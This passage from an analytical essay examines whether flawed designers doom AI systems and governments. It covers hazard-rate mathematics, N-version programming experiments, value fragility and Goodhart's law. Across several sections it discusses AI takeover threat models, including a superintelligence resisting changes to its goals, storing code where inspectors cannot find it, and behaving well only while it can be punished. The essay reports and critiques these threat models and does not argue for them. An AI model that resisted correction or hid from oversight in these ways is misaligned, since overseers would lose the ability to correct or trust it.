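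Grace thinks the altered argument identifies real problems with corporations. She also anticipates the obvious objections that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, or that they aren't clever or single-minded enough to take over. If so, she replies, the original argument must include these conditions, so that it applies to AI but not to corporations. Extinction doesn't follow from imperfect goals alone. Elsewhere in the essay, she says the question is whether people can get an AI's values close enough to their own, and that nobody knows how close they need to be.

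*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to her choice of comparison. It argues that the greatest danger should come from the most powerful AI systems, so the right comparison is with the most powerful human organisations, the governments of the United States and China. This correction is fair, because governments have fought world wars and still keep nuclear arsenals. They are much better evidence than corporations that a flawed organisation can cause a catastrophe, though they don't show that it must cause one.

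### Given enough time

The pessimist can grant every objection so far and still argue that people's luck has to run out eventually, even if the flaws offset each other this year and people catch the dangerous ones next year.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer and co-inventor of public-key cryptography, applied this reasoning to nuclear war in the 1980s. In *Nuclear War*, he imagines a man who plays Russian roulette every day. With a six-chambered revolver, the man probably won't last a week. With a 600-chambered revolver, he has only about a 5% chance of dying in the first month and may live for years, but he will certainly shoot himself eventually if he never stops playing. Hellman thought that every small war, computer error and false alarm pulled the trigger of a revolver aimed at civilisation. American systems produced 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980.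 He argued that halving the arsenals would only delay the war.

Hellman is right that lowering a constant risk of catastrophe only delays it. The calculation uses a hazard rate, the probability that a system fails in a given period if it has survived until then. If the hazard of catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A hazard of 1% a year leaves a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.7% chance of lasting 500 years. Cutting the hazard to 0.1% a year raises the 500-year figure to 61%, but the chance of lasting 5,000 years is again about 0.7%.

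The result is different if the hazard keeps falling. Suppose it starts at 1% and falls by 2% of its value each year, to 0.98% in the second year and about 0.96% in the third. The hazards for all future years then add up to 0.01 ÷ 0.02, or 0.5, and the chance of survival levels off near 61%. The last row of the table below shows a hazard that instead falls to a half of 1% in the second year, a third of 1% in the third, and so on.

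| Yearly hazard of catastrophe | Chance of surviving 100 years | 500 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 1%, then 2% lower each year | 65% | 61% | 61% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 0 |

In general, as long as no single year's hazard reaches 1, eventual catastrophe is certain if and only if the hazards add up to infinity. The chance of surviving a year with hazard *p* is 1 − *p*, which is never larger than *e*^(−*p*), so the chance of surviving every year is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the hazards. If that sum grows without limit, the chance shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some year total less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after that year is then below one half, and the chance of getting that far is above zero, so people have some chance of surviving for good.

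In the last row of the table, the hazards add up to infinity, so catastrophe is certain to come eventually. But they add up so slowly that the chance of surviving the first billion years is still about 81%. Proof that a system must eventually fail is therefore not, by itself, much reason for the people living under it to worry.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, derive the same rule for a hazard that changes continuously, and apply it to civilisation as a whole. In their simplest model the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so if technology stopped advancing, the hazard would stay fixed above zero and catastrophe would be certain. They say that a world thrown back to 1924 would have to face its nuclear standoffs again, and that with enough repetitions one of them would presumably go wrong. An unamendable constitution would be in the same position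 if the dangers it creates never diminished.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason why the hazard might fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to spend more on safety. In their model, the hazard can rise at first and later fall fast enough for its sum over time to be finite. This assumes a planner who makes sensible trade-offs, which is a strong assumption when the question is whether human flaws doom the systems people build. They also concede that their simplest model gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer, and they cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people mostly assert that it will be without a strong defence.

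In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye questions the roulette comparison. Coin flips are independent, but a small accidental conflict may lead governments to take precautions that make a larger war less likely. Conditions are also more likely to change over a longer period. Nye admits that nobody knows the probabilities. Hellman might have accepted much of this, because he mainly wanted to persuade people to "put down the gun", which makes sense only if they can change the risk.

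The LessWrong author calculates that a daily reliability of about 0.99981 gives an even chance of surviving ten years alongside a superintelligent AI. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. That reliability amounts to a 6.7% risk of extinction every year, which leaves about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving a century. But how reliability changes over time matters more than where it starts. If people learned enough to halve the risk every year, the same starting reliability would give them an 87% chance of surviving forever.

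### "Just wait longer"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims that every security system will eventually fail. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) calls this the "Fundamental Theorem of Security" and adds, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." (The second author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is apparently a joke.) The paper points out that people have picked locks, bribed police officers, hijacked aircraft and escaped from the most secure prisons. It also lists AI failures from 1959 to 2016 and generalises that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it.

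The theorem is an unproven generalisation from experience. No system's survival can disprove it, because a system that has worked for 300 years may still fail next year. By the rule about hazards, the claim holds only for systems whose hazards add up to infinity, and a list of past failures can't show that this is true of every system. Yampolskiy himself names a possible exception in a later paper, where he says that engineers can verify a noughts-and-crosses program line by line and that such a program is fully controllable and safe.

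The theorem also covers failures of any size. The list includes a digital assistant that began addressing its user as Ambulance after the user said "call me an ambulance", and a champion Go program that lost a game. A few failures are much graver, including a fatal accident in a self-driving car, but none killed people on a mass scale. A Soviet early-warning system came closest in 1983, when it mistakenly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm.

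Yampolskiy knows that most failures are survivable, so he makes further claims to get from imperfection to doom. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he says that someone whose account is hacked gets a new password and moves on, whereas with existential risks "you only get one chance". *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) adds that partial safety doesn't exist when humanity's existence is at stake. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks his interview into numbered premises, includes his point that such a system could store parts of its code outside itself, where nobody inspecting the system would find them.

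He still compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that people would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never made one mistake, however much it improved itself and whoever attacked it. The comparison is too strong. Laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, but no known law prevents software from avoiding fatal errors for a long time. He also told Fridman that the software would need zero bugs for a hundred years or more, but people only need to fix any fatal bug before it kills them. A 90% chance of doing so for a century requires a yearly risk of failure of about 0.1%, which is a severe but finite demand.

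His stronger point is the prediction he and his co-author made in 2016 that AI failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI became more capable. If that continued without limit, the hazards would add up to infinity and the pessimists would be right about AI. But the list can't show that the hazard is rising, because it records only the first failure of each kind. Engineers were also putting more AI to more uses throughout the period, so the number of failures could rise while each system became safer. Finding out whether the hazard is rising or falling requires counting failures against the number of systems and the time they have run.

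### What the argument has to add

A flaw ends in catastrophe only if three further conditions hold:

- The flaw is severe, so that it can cause mass death or irreversible harm.
- Nobody can correct it in time.
- Nothing outside the system can limit the harm.

The town with the bad garbage rule met none of these conditions. The worst likely result was rubbish along the highway, and the council could rewrite the rule. If the reservoir had become polluted, other towns could have sent water.

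Some invented numbers show how much these conditions matter. Suppose a government has a 20% chance each year of a serious failure. One in ten of these failures could become catastrophic, people inside the government miss one in ten of those, and outsiders fail to contain one in five of the ones insiders miss. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.04%, and the chance of avoiding one for 500 years is about 82%. If the same government ruled the whole world, there would be no outsiders, so the yearly risk would rise to 0.2% and the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 500 years would fall to 37%. If it also suppressed everyone inside it who might correct a mistake, the yearly risk would be 2% and that chance would be about 1 in 24,000.

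Its designers are no more foolish in the last case than in the first. So the pessimists have a better argument against an unchecked singleton than against designed government in general. Bostrom attached much the same warning to his own forecast.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker observe that after thousands of years of education, law, religion and punishment, nobody has found a way to produce a reliably safe human being. People still lie, steal and kill, usually as much as they can get away with. Society survives because it keeps these tendencies within limits, but truly powerful dictators "will enslave, commit genocide, break every law". A dictator and a pickpocket may have equally bad characters, but neighbours and police restrain the pickpocket.

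Peterson and colleagues propose that rival AI systems could restrain each other in the same way, but Yampolskiy thinks several superintelligent systems would be harder to make safe than one.

### No second try

The best-known argument that AI will kill everyone includes all three conditions. In *List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky denies that he wants perfection and asks only for some chance of survivors. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the central passage of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The passage divides the history of AI into two periods. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the second, "if a superintelligence tries to kill us it will succeed." Engineers can test their ideas only on the weaker systems, but those ideas have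 to work on the stronger ones on the first attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the flaw severe because they expect training to leave an AI with preferences incompatible with human survival. They argue that people couldn't correct it because the AI would resist, and that nobody else would be strong enough to limit the harm. Their argument also doesn't need risk to accumulate over centuries. If the first superintelligence had a 90% chance of killing everyone, humanity's chance of survival would be at most 10%, even if the risk then fell to zero.

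Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They accept that a single irreversible attempt would be dangerous, but see no reason to expect a sharp line between the time before AI could defeat people and the time after. They imagine parents using genetic engineering to have more intelligent children, generation after generation. The descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people would have had many chances to notice problems along the way. Their other example is Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but too weak to conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through this middle range, where they could resist control in some situations but not in others.

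Yudkowsky and Soares answer a version of this objection with an analogy to dragons. If people tried to enslave hostile dragons, they argue, it wouldn't matter how quickly the dragons grew up, because they would roast their captors once mature. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. They point instead to language models, arguing that from GPT-1 to GPT-5, OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, watching what went wrong and patching each version.

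The dragon story depends on an unproven assumption that the dragons stay hostile however people raise them. But gradual progress doesn't fully refute the argument either. Even if AI improves in small steps, at some point a system will for the first time be able to defeat everyone who opposes it, and no earlier test will have reproduced that situation. The earlier tests are still valuable if systems behave roughly the same before and after that point, but much less so if a system behaves well only while people can punish it.

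OpenAI's patches can't settle this, because the company applied them to models that could not refuse them. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the demand for evidence, arguing that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers provoke it in a weaker model, people dismiss the experiment as a toy. Barnett and colleagues worry about the opposite problem. They say that if good behaviour in today's systems is not evidence against the theory, then no observation could be, just as bringing cookies to the office could never disprove that a colleague plans to poison everyone. Both sides could learn from systems of intermediate capability, provided researchers can find out whether the faults they fix in them stay fixed as the systems become more capable.

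## Reliable systems built from unreliable parts

The inheritance premise includes the stronger claim that a design cannot be better than its designers. A related claim, that a whole cannot be better than its parts, is easy to test with arithmetic. Suppose three clerks each decide whether an applicant qualifies for a pension, and each gets one case in ten wrong. If the office follows the majority, it errs only when at least two clerks err. If their errors are independent, all three err with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and exactly two err with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027. The office therefore gets 2.8% of cases wrong, although each clerk gets 10% wrong. With five clerks, it gets about 0.9% wrong.

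The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result, which political theorists call the jury theorem, in 1785. An odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each has the same probability of voting correctly, independently of the others. If that probability is above one half but below 1, the majority in a group of three or more is more likely to be right than a single voter, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority about 98% of the time. If each is right only 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 voters to do as well.

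The theorem works in reverse when each voter is right less than half the time. If each of the 101 voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and the group would do far better to let one member decide. A large electorate is therefore no protection on questions where most people believe the same falsehood. The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a dam will hold is such a question, but how to share its water between farmers and a city may not be.

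Condorcet's reasoning about voters can also apply to the people who design a system. If the delegates to a constitutional convention vote on each clause separately, and each delegate is somewhat more likely than not to recognise a bad clause, the finished document can contain fewer errors than any delegate would have made alone.

### Von Neumann's unreliable machines

The calculation for the pension office assumed that the person counting the votes never made a mistake. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956. He asked how a computer or a brain could work reliably if every component sometimes misfired, including the components that check the others. He called the components organs and assumed that each had the same probability ε of erring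 on any operation, independently of everything else.

Small errors add up if nothing removes them. One of his examples is a memory circuit that preserves a signal by sending itself a pulse in every cycle. If it errs in 0.5% of cycles, its chance of holding the right value is 68% after 100 cycles and about 50% after 1,000. Gács (1986), working on the same problem, stated the general requirement that a machine must actively maintain whatever it stores.

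Von Neumann's first remedy was to build three copies of the machine, feed them the same inputs and pass their outputs through a majority organ. If each copy errs with probability η, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the same calculation used for the clerks, and it equals 0.028 when η is 0.1. A vote counter that errs 1% of the time raises the total error rate to 3.7%, still much lower than 10%.

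He then considered what happens when a machine repeats this step many times. If ε is below 1/6, the error settles at a stable level, which is a little above 10% for organs that err 8% of the time. If ε is 1/6 or more, each vote adds more error than it removes, and the output drifts towards a coin toss however accurate the inputs were. His full proof had to cover every stage of an arbitrary machine, and it needed ε below 0.73%. He said this stricter figure had no absolute significance, and later work supports him. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) reports that Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact limit for circuits of three-input components in which each component feeds only one other. The paper extends the proof to components with any odd number of inputs. With five inputs, the limit rises to about 23%.

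Tripling has two drawbacks. The number of organs triples with each step of the computation, so a calculation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many organs, a factor von Neumann put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe. The answer also comes out of a single final organ, so the machine can't be more reliable than that organ.

His second remedy, multiplexing, avoids both problems. It replaces every wire with a bundle that carries the same message. If at least 93% of the wires in a bundle are firing, the message is yes, and if at most 7% are, it is no. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. The machine performs each operation many times in parallel, on wires taken from the incoming bundles. Because this can increase the share of wrong wires, a restoring stage follows each operation. The simplest version splits the wires, shuffles them and sends them in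 groups of three through majority organs. If 20% of the wires start out wrong, about 10% will be wrong after one stage, 3% after two and 0.3% after three, assuming the organs themselves work perfectly.

Von Neumann did the detailed calculation for a different organ with two inputs, and found that ε has to be below 1.07%. With ε at 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3% of the time, but a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions only two or three times in ten billion. No single organ determines the message, so the bundle can be far more reliable than any of its parts. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He thought this was impractical with the technology of the day, but perhaps not for a brain.

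Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed a similar result for relays, which are switches that a current opens and closes: enough poor relays, properly arranged, make a circuit as reliable as anyone likes. For example, four relays can form two side-by-side paths, with two relays in a row on each, so that current can take either path. If each relay fails to close 10% of the time, the group fails to close 3.6% of the time. If each closes by mistake 10% of the time, the group does so only 2% of the time.

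These results refute the claim that a whole can't be better than its parts, but not yet the claim about designers, because von Neumann's procedure begins with a correct wiring plan. If an engineer drew the plan wrongly and then replaced every wire with 14,000 copies, the machine would reliably carry out the wrong plan.

### When the parts share a mistake

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. Suppose the pension clerks all follow a manual that gives the wrong rule for 5% of cases. Each clerk still errs 10% of the time overall, so half of that error now comes from the manual. In the other 95% of cases, each clerk errs independently with a probability of about 5.3%, which makes a majority of three wrong about 0.8% of the time. The office's total error is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%. Hiring more clerks can reduce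 the independent errors almost to nothing, but the office will still get the 5% of cases covered by the wrong rule wrong.

| Number of clerks | Each errs 10%, independently | Each errs 10%, half from a shared cause | Each errs 60%, independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 68% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 75% |

Von Neumann knew that he was assuming independent malfunctions for convenience. He wrote that it would be a good deal more realistic to let them depend on each other and on the state of the whole network. He also warned that his bundles needed thorough shuffling, because otherwise a wrong signal could keep returning to the organ that produced it and the error would persist.

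The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled, in *The Stability of Biological Systems*, that von Neumann used to ask how he could drink three glasses of whiskey and still think, speak and walk. Alcohol shifts the firing threshold of every neuron at once, so extra neurons of the same kind would not help. McCulloch looked instead for circuits that still give the right output when all the thresholds shift together. His approach reduces the damage from a shared cause by changing the design rather than adding copies.

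### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Design errors matter most for the inheritance premise, and there is less reason to expect them to be independent. Eckhardt and colleagues, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, point out that spare hardware parts work so well because parts can wear out independently, but that the same conclusion doesn't immediately follow for mistakes in software. Some engineers still hoped that redundancy would work for software too. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output.

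John Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, the specification of a simple anti-missile system. Each student wrote a program that took in simulated radar reflections, checked fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment, and each got a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.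 They counted a program as failing a case if any of its 241 results differed.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed on the same input, and in two of those cases eight failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software researcher's blog, calculates that there would have been about 127 shared failures if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's own test put the actual number about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts.

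Some students made the same mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can compute the angle they form at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four others assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers off. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Working at a different university or having more experience gave little protection. The shared failures they analysed involved both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had several faults in common with other students.

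Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a pioneer of the method, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment was a classroom exercise with casual methods and too little testing. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults beforehand. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had counted similar faults and had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. The specification in the critics' study was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

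Their reply is persuasive on the main point, because whether programs fail independently is a statistical question and only they had tested it. Eckhardt's NASA team, which included one of the critics, later ran the same kind of test on twenty programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis of independence. But the critics were right to want evidence from professionals, because all these experiments used students.

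According to the reply, many of the faults behind the shared failures looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs. They caused failures on the same inputs because those inputs were hard to handle. Designers may therefore fail together on a difficult problem even if they share no particular misconception.

Voting still improved reliability. On average, a single program failed in 7 cases out of 10,000 and a majority vote of three failed in 0.4, a reduction by a factor of about seventeen. Based on the programs' individual records, the factor would have been more than six hundred if their failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should not count on the larger figure, but they never claimed that voting doesn't work.

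In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 23 language models as the programmers. Each model was given the original specification and asked for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, against about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting again helped, though less than before. On average, single programs failed 387 times and majorities of three failed 131 times, although about two thirds of possible trios never failed.

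Using different programming languages did little to stop the programs from failing together. Shape of Code counts 426 shared failures among the Pascal programs alone and 424 in each of the other two groups. Since the total for all the programs together was only 429, programs in all three languages must have failed on nearly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the common faults they examined came from ambiguity in it. If Ron and colleagues are right about their own programs, those programs failed together partly because they shared a specification.

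### What this means for governments

People who design governments are more like the students than like vacuum tubes. They read many of the same books and face the same hard problems, so their mistakes are likely to overlap. When forty countries copy one constitution, they also copy its flaws, so their agreement is weak evidence that the design is sound. Inviting people from distant places to write a constitution may help less than one would hope, as the two universities show.

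Still, the strong half of the inheritance premise is false as a general rule. A group can outperform its members even when they share some biases, and only the shared part of their error limits how accurate the group can be. To conclude that a constitution can't be better than its authors, a pessimist would have to show that their errors are almost entirely shared, or that most of them are usually wrong.

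Shared errors are a problem for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, because agreement among billions of people is strong evidence only if their errors have different sources. If everyone has inherited the same bias, that bias will look like coherence. Yudkowsky relied on better knowledge and clearer thinking to remove such biases, rather than on the number of people who agree, so his scheme depends on how well the AI can correct for them.

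Madison's rule that each department should have little say in appointing the others can keep their errors independent. A party that controls the presidency, both houses and the choice of judges is a common cause of failure, because one mistaken belief within it can disable every check at once.

Sometimes a system only has to detect that its parts disagree, without working out which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe a system at the Swedish State Railways that ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever their results differed. A legislature with two houses works somewhat like this, since a bill that only one house passes leaves the law as it was. The method is safe when stopping is safe, as it is for a train at a red light. During an epidemic, people may die while a country tries to agree on how to respond.

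Replacing many governments with one also removes the protection of having several that can fail independently. If five states each have a 10% chance of ruining themselves in the next century, independently of each other, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000. If a single world government has the same 10% chance, the chance that everyone lives under a ruined government is 10%. A world government could keep many independent courts and provinces, which would catch some errors. But they would all depend on the same constitution, so a flaw in its most basic rules could affect all of them.

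The comparison changes if one state's ruin can destroy the others. The chance that at least one of the five fails is 41%, so if any such failure would start a war that killed everybody, five states would be about four times as dangerous as one. Bostrom's argument for a singleton draws on dangers that states pose to one another, such as arms races, while his warning about putting all the eggs in one basket concerns failures that don't spread between states. The safest number of governments therefore depends on both how often they fail and how far their failures spread.

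It also depends on how independent the states would be, which is very hard to measure for rare disasters. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. American aviation regulators ask that critical systems on airliners fail no more than once in a billion hours, and nobody can run enough tests to observe how such rare failures coincide. Programmers can run a program a million times before anyone's life depends on it, but historians have only a few hundred states to compare, and most of those traded with, fought or imitated one another.

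## When a small error in a goal causes a large loss

Only severe flaws can end in catastrophe, and most flaws aren't severe. The best theoretical reason to expect severe ones is value fragility, the claim that a powerful optimiser with slightly wrong values would produce a future worth almost nothing. An optimiser is anything that searches for the action that scores highest by some standard, so a planning ministry can be one as well as an AI. If the claim is true, designers who get a powerful ruler's goals nearly right may do no better than designers who get them completely wrong.

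In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless something that has inherited human morals in detail shapes it. He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. Another might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they correspond to anything, so it would feel as if it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so that nobody would be there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether that one is possible.)

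Yudkowsky argues that human boredom is a quirk of evolution, and that even a very intelligent mind might not find endless repetition pointless. He says most optimisers would explore only as long as exploring was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. He would welcome a galaxy of beings whose lives he could never understand, but he thinks it will exist only if something that values variety works to create it.

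His claim has a limit that people often forget when they repeat it: "Not every single blow will shatter all value." It is also separate from the claim that human values are complicated. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky defines complexity by the large amount of information an AI would need to act well without consulting people again. Something complicated can still tolerate errors, just as a three-page stew recipe may still work after the cook makes several mistakes.

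### Misweighting a good and leaving it out

An example shows why some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose a planner divides ten units of resources between food and medicine, and the true value of *a* units of food and *b* units of medicine is ln *a* + ln *b*. With logarithms, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and having no food or no medicine is infinitely bad. The best split is five units of each, which is worth about 3.22.

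Suppose the planner gives the two goods the wrong weights. If food gets a share *w* of the weight, the planner spends 10*w* on food and the rest on medicine. The last column of the table shows how large a perfectly divided budget would need to be to produce an equally good result.

| Weight on food and medicine | Units chosen | True value | Equivalent budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 5 and 5 | 3.22 | 10 |
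| 60 : 40 | 6 and 4 | 3.18 | 9.8 |
| 90 : 10 | 9 and 1 | 2.20 | 6.0 |
| 99 : 1 | 9.9 and 0.1 | −0.01 | 2.0 |
| 100 : 0 | 10 and 0 | falls without limit | 0 |

Getting the weights wrong by ten percentage points wastes only about 2% of the budget. Near the best split, the loss in value is roughly four times the square of the error, so a one-point error loses a hundredth as much value as a ten-point error. A planner who gives medicine no weight has no reason to stop cutting it, whereas one who gives it even 1% of the weight will stop once the remaining doses become valuable enough.

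The result also depends on how badly people need the omitted good. If the true value were √*a* + √*b*, the best split would be worth 4.47 and a planner who ignored medicine would still get 3.16, a loss of 29%. An omitted good may also be produced as a by-product. A reader of the LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* pointed out that nobody is trying to maximise carbon dioxide, yet the modern world produces plenty of it.

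Adding an extra goal to a mind's values may do less harm than leaving one out. The post considers a mind that has all of humanity's values plus some other aim, such as making paperclips. If the other aim can never add more than one unit to the total score, the mind will never give up more than one unit of human value for it, which may be a small loss. The post concludes that human values are fragile while somebody is trying to define them but "reasonably robust" once the definition is complete.

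The loss also depends on how far the planner pursues the flawed goal. Suppose the planner cares only about food but starts with 2 units of food and 8 of medicine, and moves one unit from medicine to food every month. People become better off for the first three months, as the value rises from 2.77 to 3.22. After six months they are back where they started, and after seven they are much worse off. Someone who judged the goal by the first three months would have called it a success.

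### The theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. A person gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world to score higher on that goal until it gets as close as possible to the highest achievable score.

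Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its goal omits will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by giving up a little of it and using the resources to gain a little of something its goal includes.

A minimum need not be terrible. If medicine could never fall below 2 units, the planner who cares only about food would choose 8 and 2, worth 2.77. The second theorem therefore requires that, for any level of utility, the achievable states at least that good form a compact set. Here that means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse. When this condition holds, optimising any fixed, incomplete goal will eventually push utility down to any given level, however low, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is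 also necessary, because without it a robot could pursue some incomplete goal without limit while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

The condition holds if there are diminishing returns and if some technical assumptions about how benefits and costs add up are met. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. If the scores are equal, each is 5 and the total is 20. If the ranking system optimizes only revenue and quality and the other two fall to zero, the total is about 14. In their simulation, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting point, whichever two attributes the system optimized.

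This is the strongest formal support for the pessimists' third premise, since it covers every incomplete goal and every method of optimising it. But it assumes that nobody ever changes the goal and that the robot never stops optimising, and it does not establish how long the decline takes. Few governments have behaved like that robot, because ministries disagree about priorities and lose interest in their targets, and governments get voted out.

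People can't realistically avoid this loss by specifying the goal completely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compare an AI's goal to an employment contract. Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, because courts can't enforce some terms, and sometimes because a party gains from leaving a gap. They think it is routinely impossible to specify an AI's goal perfectly for similar reasons, and that researchers should design for the difference between the goal an AI is given and what people want.

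Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two main remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change anything its goal doesn't mention, so that any gain measured by that goal is a real gain. But people would have to protect a long list of things they had failed to think of. The rule can also block improvements. For example, it would freeze the planner's budget at 2 units of food and 8 of medicine.

The other remedy is to let people revise the goal at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This isn't enough if the robot may destroy things for no benefit, because it could do unlimited harm before the first review. But if it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly, people can tell it to pursue whatever they currently value most at the margin and choose again when that changes. A supervisor who reviewed the planner every three months would stop it at 5 and 5, while one who came once a year would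 find the medicine gone. Combining both remedies works better still. If each new goal includes only the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, and the robot leaves the rest alone, the process converges on the best achievable state.

According to these proofs, supervisors can correct the robot only if it acts slowly enough for them to keep up and does not stop them from changing its goal.

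### When chasing a measure harms the goal

According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised it in this form. Mathematicians have recently tried to work out when the law is true.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that the answer depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often the measure is wrong by a huge amount. They assumed that the error was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. They write the measure as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the true goal and ξ the discrepancy, and treat optimisation as selecting only cases in which *M* exceeds an ever higher threshold. They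 define four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure stops being informative, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

A civil service might hire by examination, where *G* is a candidate's competence and ξ is everything else that affects the score. If *G* and ξ are independent, both follow bell curves and *G* varies more, the exam still selects well. With a variance of 4 for *G* and 1 for ξ, candidates who score above a very high threshold *m* have an average competence of about 0.8*m*. The examiners can hardly tell which of two top candidates is better, but both are excellent.

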